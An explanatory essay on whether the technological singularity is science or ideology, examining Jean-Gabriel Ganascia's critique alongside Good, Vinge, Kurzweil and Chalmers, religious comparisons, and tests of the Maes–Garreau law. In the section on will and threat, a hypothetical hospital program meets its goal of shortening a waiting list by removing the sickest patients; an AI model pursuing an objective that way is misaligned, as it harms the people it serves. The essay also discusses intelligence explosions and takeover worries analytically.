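# Is the technological singularity science or ideology, and can AI create new concepts?

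## What the singularity claim says and what its critics deny

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which humans can no longer predict or control technological change driven by machine intelligence. The word was first used in mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite, as density does at the centre of a black hole. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) traces the technological use to a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958, in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress and of "some essential singularity in the history of the race". For decades afterwards, the subject appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. By July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was publicly saying that the world had already entered the singularity.

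Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a French computer scientist and philosopher at Sorbonne University, thinks the singularity is a myth. He used to chair the ethics committee of the CNRS, the French national research centre. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 issue of The UNESCO Courier, he attributed the belief that machines will outgrow humans to science fiction, and said that machines remain tied to the objectives people assign them. At least three different claims go by the name "singularity", so we need to know which one a critic is denying before we can judge the denial.

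### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine, in a passage that Chalmers quotes, as one that greatly outdoes even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could build something better than any machine people could build, itself included. Its successor would be better still at design, and the process would repeat. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Many AI researchers now speak of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research to make the next AI more capable. Good also thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

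Good's passage gives little attention to the possibility that each machine may improve on the last by a smaller amount. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), made the missing condition explicit by comparing the process to a nuclear chain reaction: each improvement has to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Whether it would is a question for models of growth. The answer may also depend on which parts of AI development the feedback loop includes. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop that involves only software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that also needs AI to take over chip production. The third has the longest delays because it requires new factories.

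Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that once minds greater than human exist, "our models must be discarded", because the old rules no longer describe what drives events. He had introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he treated the event there as inevitable and the technical route to it as unpredictable and unimportant. In 1993 he did describe routes, naming computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He added that competition would push governments and firms to pursue these routes whatever laws were passed.

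The usual argument for this is an analogy with chess. To predict where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move, you must play as well as it does; likewise, to predict what a superhuman mind will do, you must be as clever as it is. The example proves less than Vinge needs, because a weak player who can't predict the computer's next move can still say with some confidence who will win. It is possible to predict an outcome without knowing the steps, at least when you know what the stronger party is trying to achieve.

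In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the pace of technological change grows exponentially because people use the products of one stage of technology to build the next. Success attracts more money and effort, so the rate of growth also increases. Any single method eventually exhausts its potential, but another then replaces it and overall growth continues. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001.

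Much of the popular evidence for this view is Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It describes a trend in one industry, not a law of nature. Kurzweil himself expected it to end by 2019 and some other technology to continue the trend.

Computing speed per dollar is much easier to measure than "years of progress", so a sceptic will want to challenge Kurzweil's step from computers to technology in general.

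A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. If computer hardware stopped improving tomorrow, but a program then found a better way to write programs and its successor did the same, Good would be right and Kurzweil wrong. If the curves kept rising because people kept making better tools, and no machine ever designed its own successor, Kurzweil's law would hold without an intelligence explosion. Vinge's claim of unpredictability requires neither scenario, because a single jump to superhuman intelligence, for example through biology, might be enough to spoil human forecasts even if no further jump followed.

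In their strong forms the claims conflict. Yudkowsky pointed out in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post that anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the year 2099 contradicts Vinge, who holds that no such prediction is possible. Such a forecast also contradicts the strong version of Good's claim, in which progress would outpace the old curve. Kurzweil rejects Vinge's horizon. He thinks people can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, and he expects them to keep up by merging with their machines. He also concedes that growth stays finite throughout, and that the curve has no mathematical break, only a stretch so steep that it looks like one to people today.

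Eden (2016) nonetheless proposes in *The Singularity Controversy* that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This fits Kurzweil only on a rather generous reading of "discontinuity" as a turning point in human history, not a gap in a curve. The three elements still help sort critics by which ones they reject. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank the next step above earlier rises in complexity.

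### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do. Definitions vary, and Fisher and Severini use a looser one, AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers takes "far" to mean at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Both terms refer to levels of ability, whereas the singularity, on any of the accounts above, is an event or a period.

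The difference matters because AI could reach one level and stop there. Chalmers divides Good's argument into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human; and that will soon lead to superintelligence. Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. Someone who thinks AGI is close may still doubt the second and third premises. Chalmers defends the argument but puts little trust in forecasts based on hardware, because he thinks the main obstacle is software.

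Suppose that processors double in speed for every two years of design work, and that AI of human level takes over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years. In theory, speed then passes every finite limit within four years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Chalmers, who credits this "speed explosion" to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, grants that physics would halt it at some point, and notes that it could happen without any gain in intelligence. Vinge had made that last point by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. If not, faster hardware alone will not produce superintelligence in the sense that matters to Vinge, and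 it becomes important whether a machine can arrive at ideas of a kind it did not start with.

Critics object to different parts of this argument. Chalmers mentions Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who rejected its first step by arguing that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought. John Searle argued that even a perfect emulation might lack a mind. The practical worry would remain, because a system that behaves superintelligently would change the world whether or not it understood anything. Eden reports that other critics call the claims speculative, empirically unsound or pseudo-scientific. The charge of pseudo-science concerns how people argue for the singularity, and a critic could make it without taking a position on whether machines can think.

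### Three separate questions

In public debate, people often confuse three separate questions: whether claims about the singularity are scientific, whether they are true, and whether a machine can form a concept nobody taught it.

A scientific claim must be testable, meaning that we can say in advance which observations would count against it. An ideology is a set of beliefs that people hold or spread more for the interests or hopes they serve than for the evidence behind them. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which shows that a claim can meet this condition of science and still be false. A forecast at slightly better than even odds can miss without refuting the reasoning behind it, but the date gave critics something to check. A belief held for ideological reasons may also be correct, as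 when a company believes in superintelligence because it profits from talk of it. Vinge was more forthcoming than many of his successors about what would count against his claim. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that if it failed to happen, we might see hardware performance level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work.

Even if a singularity claim were true, that would not settle whether AI can create new concepts either. If drugs and implants made people so much more intelligent in 2040 that history became impossible to predict, Vinge would have been right that this could happen, since he listed such routes alongside AI. But this would not show whether a machine can form a concept, because people would have done the thinking.

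A program might sort hospital records and find a group of patients whom no doctor had grouped together, where membership in the group predicts who will respond to a certain drug. On a reasonable view, the program has formed a concept. But it may be unable to design a better program, so its success would not show that an intelligence explosion is possible. A finding that machines cannot form new concepts would matter more, because repeatedly designing better machines presumably takes new ideas, and Good's mechanism could not work without them. The same finding would weaken Kurzweil's claim much less, because he expects people and machines to think together.

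Ganascia's position in The UNESCO Courier shows that the questions can be answered separately. He dismissed AGI as the product of a fertile imagination, but he described the founding conjecture of AI research as still open after sixty years. That conjecture holds that a computer could reproduce every cognitive function, including scientific discovery and artistic creativity.

### What counts as a new concept

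A concept is a reusable way of grouping or relating things that supports new inferences, whether or not it has a name. A commuter who notices that the buses are slow at eight in the morning and again at half past five has the concept of a rush hour, even if she has never heard the term. She can use it to guess that the trams will be full too, and that the roads will be clear on a public holiday. It is a concept because it supports such guesses, which a list of slow buses would not.

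"New" can mean new to the system or new to humanity. The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew this distinction for people, calling the two kinds psychological and historical creativity. A child who works out unaided that adding up the odd numbers from 1 always gives a square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9) has found something new to her, though mathematicians have known it since antiquity. It is difficult to show that a machine found an idea unaided, because one has to know what its makers built in and what its training data contained. To show that the idea is new to humanity, one has to search the human record, and a failed search may only have missed an earlier source. A result can also be new without being a new concept, as when someone multiplies two very long random numbers and gets a product that probably nobody has ever written down.

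Boden also distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a cook adds chilli to chocolate cake. Exploratory creativity searches within a given set of rules, as when a knitter finds a pattern new to her circle using only stitches they all know. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as when friends who have played a card game for years decide that the lowest score now wins. Hands they used to dread become good ones, and they have to work out their tactics from scratch.

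The line between exploring and transforming is less firm than the examples suggest, because it depends on where one draws the original boundary. One could say the card players were exploring the larger space of all possible card games, in which "highest score wins" was only one option. The players can at least say what the rules were before that evening. For a computer program, somebody has to decide whether "the rules" are the instructions its programmers wrote, the patterns it learned in training, or everything it could in principle compute. The same output may break the rules under one of these definitions and follow them under another.

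## Ganascia's case in his own texts

Ganascia's longest argument against the singularity is *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017), a 135-page essay subtitled "Should we fear artificial intelligence?" He returned to the subject in a 2018 UNESCO Courier article, and in 2024 he discussed it with the marketing writer Yann Gourvennec in Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?*. He was still debating it in February 2025, when he was a guest on a radio programme called "From Weak AI to Strong AI: Paranoia", according to a notice from Sorbonne University's AI centre, SCAI's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025).

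He doesn't lay out his argument in numbered steps, but one can reconstruct it as five premises:

1. A trend in hardware need not continue.
2. More computing power is not more intelligence.
3. A scenario that no experiment or observation supports is a story, not a scientific result.
4. The story of the singularity resembles older religious stories.
5. Technology firms gain from telling it.

None of these premises rules out a singularity. The two about hardware are objections to one argument for it. The demand for experiments puts the burden of proof on those who believe in it, and the remarks about religion and money explain why people might believe in it without proof. European Scientist, a magazine that quotes the book in translation, reads Ganascia as making the stronger claim that the singularity is "very unlikely to ever happen at all". To support that claim, he needs a positive reason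 to think it won't happen.

### Chips, computing power and intelligence

In a passage that European Scientist translates, Ganascia calls the continuation of Moore's law "purely hypothetical". He is right, but the same is true of any trend that people extend into the future. A town that has grown for sixty years may shrink next year, but its planners would be foolish to assume so without a reason. Likewise, someone who wants to show that a trend will probably stop has to say what will stop it. For Moore's law, the obvious candidate is that transistors cannot shrink for ever, as Leroux and Larivée (2025) point out in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, where they build on Ganascia's book. They also cite signs that the doubling has already slowed.

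This weakens Kurzweil's case less than it might seem to, because he expects another technology to take over from the silicon chip. But the premise applies to that expectation too, arguably with more force, since engineers can estimate how much further silicon chips can improve but can't examine a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Kurzweil also extends his curve back to the origin of life. Yehezkel Ben-Ari, an admiring reader of Ganascia's book, objects in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers of Artificial Intelligence* (Le blog de Benari, 2017) that the five or six mass extinctions, the earliest 445 million years ago, do not fit an exponential function. The extinctions do rule out uninterrupted progress, but Kurzweil could reply that a curve can rise over the long run despite severe setbacks, as stock markets have, so the extinctions alone don't refute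 his forecast.

Ganascia also argues that there is "no direct link" between a machine's computing power and its ability to simulate intelligence. Even if Moore's law held, he writes, ultra-intelligent machines would not inevitably follow. A faster computer runs a bad chess program more quickly but doesn't make it a good one. Careful advocates of the singularity accept this. Chalmers thinks software is the main obstacle, and Vinge makes much the same point with his example of a dog's mind run at high speed. The premise does defeat predictions that derive a date for superintelligence directly from processor speeds.

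It does not refute the view that the link is indirect but reliable, and Ganascia's own history of AI offers some support for that view. In The UNESCO Courier he divides the field's history into six stages, from an early "time of the prophets" to a renaissance that began in 2010. He attributes the renaissance partly to the power of machines, which made it possible to exploit enormous quantities of data with deep learning, a technique that uses networks of artificial neurons. On his account, the advance needed that power, though power alone didn't produce it. Fertiliser also has only an indirect link with the price of bread, yet someone who knows how harvests respond to it can make a decent forecast of that price.

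In the 2024 interview, Ganascia gave another reason for doubting that machines will overtake us. He argued that intelligence is a set of abilities (perception, reasoning, memory and communication), so there is no single thing for machines to have more of. He cited the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have multiple intelligences, and brain imaging in which the active areas differ between people. He concluded that intelligence "cannot be general, since it varies for each individual".

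This doesn't follow. Physical fitness also varies between people, and runners and weightlifters train different muscles, but a third person may still be fitter than both in every respect. More importantly, AGI as usually defined doesn't require a single faculty. A system that did every intellectual task as well as a person would count even if it consisted of a hundred unrelated specialized programs.

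Ganascia says that machines may well do better than humans at each cognitive capacity, but he denies that this would make them more intelligent than us, because they have no consciousness. But Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it could do, so a machine that outperformed humans at every cognitive capacity would meet his definition whether or not it was conscious. The disagreement is then about the word "intelligent", and even if Ganascia is right about that, an intelligence explosion is no less likely.

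### A story without experiments

In 2018 Ganascia wrote that the idea of AGI owes more to science fiction than to any reality "confirmed by experiments and empirical observations". He objects to people treating science fiction as a forecast, not to the genre itself. Under the name Gabriel Naëj, he published a novel about a young man whose mother arranges to have her mind uploaded after her death and returns in the body of a sex robot.

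An idea's origin in fiction is very weak evidence against it, so the premise depends on the lack of evidence for the singularity. Nobody can run an experiment on an event that hasn't happened, but astronomers can predict next year's eclipse from a theory that has correctly predicted a great many earlier ones. No theory of machine intelligence has a record like that. So the premise shows that believers in the singularity often speak with more confidence than they have earned, though it can't show that they are wrong.

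It also depends on the evidence available at the time, as Ganascia acknowledges with the words "at least for now". Researchers can measure parts of Good's mechanism, such as whether AI systems shorten the time it takes to build their successors, and Ganascia would have to reconsider his claim after each new measurement.

European Scientist groups the singularity with teleportation, as ideas that have contributed to the success of science fiction and that some scientists now call possible. The case against teleporting a person is much stronger than Ganascia's case against the singularity. The magazine quotes the physicist Anton Zeilinger, who says that if you burned the information in one human body's particles onto CDs, the stack would reach from the Sun to the centre of the Milky Way. This is a positive reason to expect failure, because it identifies an obstacle and roughly how big it is.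 Ganascia's premises contain nothing comparable. We learn from them that nobody has shown that the singularity is coming, but not what would prevent it.

In the book, Ganascia also accuses believers of dodging tests. He writes that in 1993 the year 2023 was a comfortable thirty years away, but by 2010 it was getting close, so Kurzweil proposed an extension of just over thirty years, which spared him from having to give "empirical guarantees". But the two dates come from different people. Vinge made the 1993 forecast and said he would be surprised if the event came after 2030. Kurzweil's later date, 2045, was a separate forecast based on his own curves, so a failure of Vinge's forecast would not count against it. The charge would be serious if one person had kept moving his date, because a forecast that its author can always postpone is not testable.

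In 2024 Ganascia told Gourvennec that the singularity, which Vinge had predicted for 2023, was clearly not here yet. He was right, but Vinge's outer limit was 2030, so it was too early to close the matter. A missed date also doesn't mean that the predicted event will never happen. In his 2018 article, Ganascia recalls that Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, declared in 1958 that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years. He adds that a computer beat the reigning champion in 1997.

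### The religious resemblance

Ganascia compares the moving dates predicted for the singularity with medieval predictions of the End of Days. The book's blurb calls the singularity a new millenarianism, the belief that the world will soon be totally transformed and that a new age will follow. Ben-Ari was struck by the book's parallel with the monotheistic religions and their faith in a better world.

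Ganascia is also associated with two other comparisons. The first likens belief in the singularity to Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements that regarded the material world as a botched creation and promised escape from it through secret knowledge. The second uses "pseudomorphosis", a term that the German historian Oswald Spengler borrowed from mineralogy, where it refers to a mineral that takes on the outward shape of another one it has replaced. Applied to the singularity, the term would mean that a religious hope has taken on the outward shape of a science. Neither comparison appears in the 2018 article or the 2024 interview, so attributing them to Ganascia would require checking the wording of the book first.

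The comparison with Gnosticism is weak. *Is transhumanism a form of gnosis?* applies the philosopher Hans Jonas's definition of Gnosticism to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to carry people past their biological limits by technical means. It concludes that transhumanism resembles a religion but hardly counts as a gnosis. Joachim of Fiore, a medieval abbot who expected a new age to begin within history, may be a closer match, and that would fit the blurb's mention of millenarianism.

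Whichever comparison is best, a prediction is not false just because it resembles a religious story. A warning that the river will flood the valley by Sunday resembles the story of Noah, but the people in the valley should still check the river. The comparison can explain why the idea appeals to people who have never examined the evidence. That explanation is useful only if the evidence is poor, so the charge of religion depends on the demand for experiments and adds little to it.

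Ganascia's 2017 book treated likeness to a myth as a reason for disbelief, but his later *Mythologies de l'IA* uses myths to help readers think about a danger and ask what to do about it. According to Fabula's summary, *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Mythologies de l'IA*, the book compares the dangers of AI to the perils that Ulysses meets on his way home. In this comparison, AI holds us captive as the nymph Calypso held Ulysses, turns us into pigs as Circe did to his crew, and hypnotises us like the sirens. The fears themselves have hardly changed. Fabula lists the fears that AI will turn against us, steal our jobs and infringe our freedoms, all of which Ganascia had discussed in 2018.

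### Who gains from the story

According to Leroux and Larivée, the book compares those who sound the alarm about the singularity to a *pompier pyromane*, a firefighter who starts fires. In their account, these people also invest huge sums in the projects that might bring about the catastrophe they warn of. In the 2024 interview, Ganascia said, "Sam Altman, in fact, is the danger!" He interprets Altman's warnings as an invitation to leave everything to the experts. He also thinks that if Elon Musk protects people from AI by putting chips in their heads, Musk will decide what goes on in there.

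This is a good reason not to take a company's word for what its product will become, but it's no reason to believe the opposite. Leroux and Larivée give an example that illustrates the point, although they use it for another purpose. In 2022 the head of Nvidia, which makes graphics chips, announced that Moore's law was over. A few days later the head of Intel announced that it still held. Each statement suited the speaker's company. Nvidia had other ways of speeding up computation to sell, and Intel wanted investors to believe that its components could go on shrinking. The two statements contradict each other, so presumably one of them was true even though it served the company's interests.

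The premise also doesn't cover everyone who worries. Ganascia mentions the open letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments, and he names Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in deep learning, as one of those behind it. The 2018 issue of the Courier that carried Ganascia's article also carried an interview with Bengio about countering the monopolisation of AI research, which one wouldn't expect from someone promoting the big firms. Ganascia has to answer someone like Bengio on the merits. His answer is that in all his years of work on AI he has never seen a "non-human mind". This deserves some weight because he has taught the subject since the 1980s, but it is evidence only about the machines he has seen so far.

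### The open conjecture in the 2018 article

Ganascia dismisses AGI and leaves the founding conjecture of AI open in the same article, two positions that look hard to reconcile. He attributes the conjecture to the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956. They supposed that people could describe every cognitive function, "even scientific discovery or artistic creativity", precisely enough to program it into a computer. He writes that nothing has disproved the conjecture or irrefutably proved it, and that it remains "full of potential".

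If a computer could reproduce every cognitive function, a system that combined them all could do any intellectual task a person can do, which would make it AGI. So Ganascia cannot consistently hold both that the conjecture is open and that AGI is impossible.

He probably does not hold this view. A short introduction above the article answers "No" to the question of whether machines are likely to become smarter than humans, but it refers to Ganascia in the third person and seems to be an editor's work. In the article itself, he says the term "artificial intelligence" is used both for a scientific discipline that simulates the faculties of intelligence on machines and for an artificial being that would compete with humans. He traces the second idea back to legends such as the golem, a figure in Jewish folklore made from inanimate matter and brought to life. He declines to discuss such a being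 because, "at least for now", only imagination supports it.

Read this way, the article is consistent. The conjecture is a research hypothesis that nobody has settled, so Ganascia can treat it as an open question and still dismiss the prediction that AGI is coming, for which he thinks nobody has evidence.

To be consistent in this way, Ganascia must give up any flat claim that machines will never outgrow us. Parts of the article suggest that he would do so without much regret. In sentences that a reader might well mistake for Kurzweil's, he writes that with AI most dimensions of intelligence, "except perhaps humour", can be rationally analysed and reconstructed by computer, and that machines are "exceeding our cognitive faculties in most fields".

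Ganascia bases his denial that machines pose an existential threat on a different argument. He argues that a machine's autonomy is "purely technological", meaning that a chain of physical causes leads from the information it takes in to the decision it makes. Machines, he says, have no moral autonomy and "do not have a will of their own". This is compatible with the founding conjecture, because a computer might reproduce every cognitive function without having a will. It is also the closest he comes in his texts to giving a positive reason why machines won't take over, which the five premises do not give.

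However, the step from "no will" to "no threat" is weak. Suppose a hospital tells a program to shorten its waiting list, and the program does so by removing the sickest patients. It harms patients while keeping to its objective, even though it has no will. People may also assign terrible objectives on purpose, and Ganascia himself mentions in the article that robots are fighting wars in place of humans. To rule out a threat, he would have to show that people can always specify what they want and can always stop a machine when they have specified it badly, and a machine's lack of will guarantees neither.

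### Will, judgement and new concepts

Gourvennec suggested to Ganascia that a machine could reprogram itself. Ganascia replied that this is exactly what machine learning means, that it is nothing new, and that what matters is whether the machine has a will. He cited Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who built a calculating machine. Pascal remarked that the machine's effects came closer to thought than anything animals do, but that it did nothing that would lead us to attribute a will to it.

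The reply leaves out a difference between ordinary learning programs, which adjust themselves within a design that people have fixed, and the machine in Good's argument, which would produce a better design. Pascal's remark also proves less than Ganascia wants, because Pascal was describing how his own machine behaved, and a machine that behaved differently might deserve a different verdict.

Ganascia distinguishes several meanings of consciousness and concedes more than the word "myth" in his title would suggest. He sees no harm in saying that a robot vacuum cleaner "knows" where the dust is; the philosopher Daniel Dennett called such things intentional systems. Consciousness can also mean reflecting on one's own conduct, and Ganascia accepts that a machine does something like this when it examines its past choices and chooses better next time. He does not accept that machines have emotions.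 He says that a car that enjoyed itself would be a disaster, because it might refuse to take its owner to a sandy beach and drive to a cinema with a clean car park instead, and that fortunately no such machine exists.

He then says that it is "absolutely essential" that machines not make decisions on their own. This rule for engineers makes sense only if machines could make such decisions. Yet later in the interview he predicts that machines "are not going to become autonomous". The fairest reading is probably that his prediction holds only if people stay vigilant.

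Ganascia makes a narrower claim about machine judgement than the view that machines can only apply rules people have taught them. In 2018 he wrote that machines "remain subjugated to the objectives that we have assigned to them". People can assign an objective without teaching rules for reaching it, as when someone tells a chess program to win but teaches it no strategy. He came closer to talking about rules in 2024, when he described his own team's work on computational ethics. In that work, the machine examines the consequences of its possible actions before acting, and takes the decisions "most in line with the prescriptions given". But this describes a kind of system he and his colleagues are trying to build, and doesn't imply that every machine must work that way.

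Ganascia does not claim in either the 2018 article or the 2024 interview that AI cannot create new concepts, though people sometimes attribute that claim to him. In the article, he includes scientific discovery among the abilities that a computer might turn out to reproduce, and he writes that machine learning already constructs knowledge automatically from huge masses of data. He comes closest to denying that AI can create new concepts in the interview, where he says that chatbots select words by probability, draw mostly on common knowledge, and go completely wrong on logic puzzles when he changes the situation a little. He was criticizing the chatbots of 2024 and did not present these faults as limits on all machines.

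On creativity, Ganascia sided with Alan Turing, who in 1950 answered the objection that a machine cannot create. Ganascia takes creation to mean producing something that surprises us. He says Turing had pointed out that a program of a few lines can behave in ways nobody could anticipate, and so "one can make machines that create". The *Illiac Suite*, a 1957 computer composition whose last movement used random elements, comes up in the interview, and Ganascia speaks warmly of Vera Molnar, who made pictures with her machines. He considers it beside the point whether a computer's fake Van Gogh is any good.

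However, surprising people requires much less than creating a new concept. A program that prints unpredictable digits may surprise everybody, but nobody can use the digits to group things or draw inferences about a new case. Ganascia can therefore agree with Turing that machines create and still have no view on whether they form concepts of their own. His only statement directly relevant to that question is that the founding conjecture, including the part about scientific discovery, remains open.

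## Historical and social evidence that the singularity works as an ideology

Ganascia is one of many writers who compare the singularity to a religion and ask who profits from it. When such critics call it an ideology, they may be making any of three charges: that the belief has the form of a religious one, that people hold or spread it because it serves their interests, or that believers shield it from refutation. One charge can be true of a belief without the others. For example, a fund manager who forecasts high returns has an interest in saying so, but the forecast isn't religious and anyone can check it in ten years.

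Each charge needs its own kind of evidence. Scholars look for religious form by comparing texts. A critic who claims that belief in the singularity serves certain interests has to show who gains, and ideally that those who gain more believe more. A critic who claims that believers shield the idea from refutation has to know what they would accept as a refutation, and their response to earlier failed forecasts is a good guide.

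### The religious form

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the popular science books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient apocalyptic writings. Geraci and Robinson report his conclusion that the books borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian texts, among them 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Corinthians and Revelation. Apocalyptic writers divide the world sharply into good and evil, and history into a dying age and a new one. In one close parallel, the dead in 1 Corinthians rise with new, spiritual bodies, and people in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books leave their bodies behind by uploading their minds into machines.

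In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci attributes the belief in transcendent machines to the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. He follows the belief through Rolling Stone, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum and official reports of the United States government. These sources show how far the belief has spread, but very little about where it came from. Its resemblance to older apocalyptic ideas doesn't prove that it descends from them, since similar things can arise separately, as wings did in bats and birds.

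Comparisons between cultures are more useful here. Geraci notes that other approaches to robots and AI are common in Japan. *Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypse*, from CenSAMM, a British centre that studies apocalyptic movements, reports that ideas like Kurzweil's were practically absent from India in the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. India had plenty of software engineers at the time. If seeing computers progress were enough to make engineers believe in the singularity, we would expect many of them to have believed in it too.

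This is probably the best evidence that culture shapes the belief, but perhaps most Indian engineers had never heard the argument. CenSAMM adds that the few Indian advocates of such ideas are growing in number as the internet and Indian speculative fiction spread. Sound scientific ideas also reach some countries decades before others.

The belief is also older than computers. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Since Adams could reach this conclusion from coal, part of the belief's appeal may lie in the story of accelerating progress, whatever the technology. Unlike the prophecies in the Book of Revelation, however, his prediction started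 from a measured quantity.

Kurzweil gives critics more evidence for the comparison with religion than Adams did. He calls the singularity our "destiny" and describes the spread of order through the universe as the purpose of technological change. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet". Fisher and Severini distinguish this strong view, that the transformation is bound to happen, from a weak view that it is only likely. They attribute the weak view to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because in 2009 he said the transformation depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought probable but not certain. The religious comparison fits the strong view much better, since no measurement could show that the universe has a purpose.

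The comparison with religion also fits some futures better than others. Eden complains that people confuse two singularities, one in which machines become superintelligent and one in which humans do by merging with technology. The promises of immortality belong mostly to the second. Someone who expects an indifferent machine to wipe out humanity doesn't expect salvation, although religious accounts of the apocalypse include damnation too.

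Roko's Basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligence, otherwise benign, that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Many readers noticed a likeness to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the consequences of wrongly disbelieving are so severe. According to *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the communities that discussed the thought experiment aimed to perfect human rationality and derided religion, yet they returned to religious stories. People can evidently reproduce a religious pattern without meaning to. Still, a single notorious thought experiment from an anonymous author is weak evidence of what those communities believed.

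In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) look for rationalist evidence (good arguments) and empiricist evidence (observations) to support belief in the singularity. They find neither and conclude that believers are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. They add that religious thinkers such as Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking.

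This charge is more serious than any likeness to scripture because it concerns believers' reasons, but believers can answer it by giving some. Good offered an argument, and Chalmers broke it into premises that readers can examine separately. Even if the premises are doubtful, the argument still gives its conclusion some support. The verdict also applies only to the evidence of 2011, so someone who accepted it then could consistently change their mind after seeing better data.

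### Do forecasters date the event within their own lifetimes?

If people believe in the singularity because they hope to escape death, that hope might lead them to predict that it will come in time to save them. This idea is known as the Maes–Garreau law, and unlike most claims about the psychology of believers, it can be tested quantitatively.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the law to Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, who looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would download their minds into silicon. She plotted the predicted dates against the year in which each forecaster would turn seventy, and the years matched. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine, who formulated the law in 2007, heard the story from Maes's colleague Rodney Brooks. According to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

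Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on a larger set of predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature, including 95 about when human-level AI would arrive.

Few of the predictions gave a single date, so Stuart Armstrong had to convert the rest to one. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster assigned a 50% likelihood, and the median answer from a survey of several experts. Some people had predicted only a lesser AI or a superintelligent one, and he left their dates uncorrected because the two kinds were about equally common. Someone else might have made some of these choices differently.

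Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's year of death for 55 of the predictions. They subtracted that year from the predicted arrival of AI, so someone likely to die in 2040 would score plus two for forecasting AI in 2042 and minus twenty for forecasting it in 2020. If the law were true, most scores would be close to zero. Only twelve of the 55, or 22%, were within five years of zero.

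The paper doesn't report how many predictions would fall close to the forecaster's expected death by chance. If the scores were spread evenly from fifty years before that death to fifty years after it, about 11% would fall in that band, so 22% could be a sign of a weak tendency. But it could also be because many forecasters put AI about twenty years ahead, which for a sixty-year-old is near his expected death even if he never considered it.

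A person who hopes AI will rescue them needs it to arrive within their lifetime, but not necessarily near the end of it. Kaj Sotala checked this weaker version in *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier account of the same database, by assuming that everyone would live to eighty. Of the 65 usable predictions, 31 put AI before the forecaster's death and 34 put it afterwards. Some people had made several predictions, so he also counted only the earliest from each. Of the remaining 46, 19 put AI within the forecaster's lifetime and the majority, 27, put it later.

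AI Impacts tried another method on an edited version of the data, measuring the correlation between people's age and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were eighty, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a seventy-year-old a wait of ten, and the correlation would be −1, the lowest possible value. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is almost zero.

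These results are strong evidence against the law for human-level AI, but weaker evidence against it for the singularity, because human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying. Maes had asked about uploading, which would. AI Impacts therefore thinks the law may still hold for uploading and the singularity. Kelly did a small search of singularity predictions and found support only for a much weaker version of the law, that many people expect the singularity within their lifetimes.

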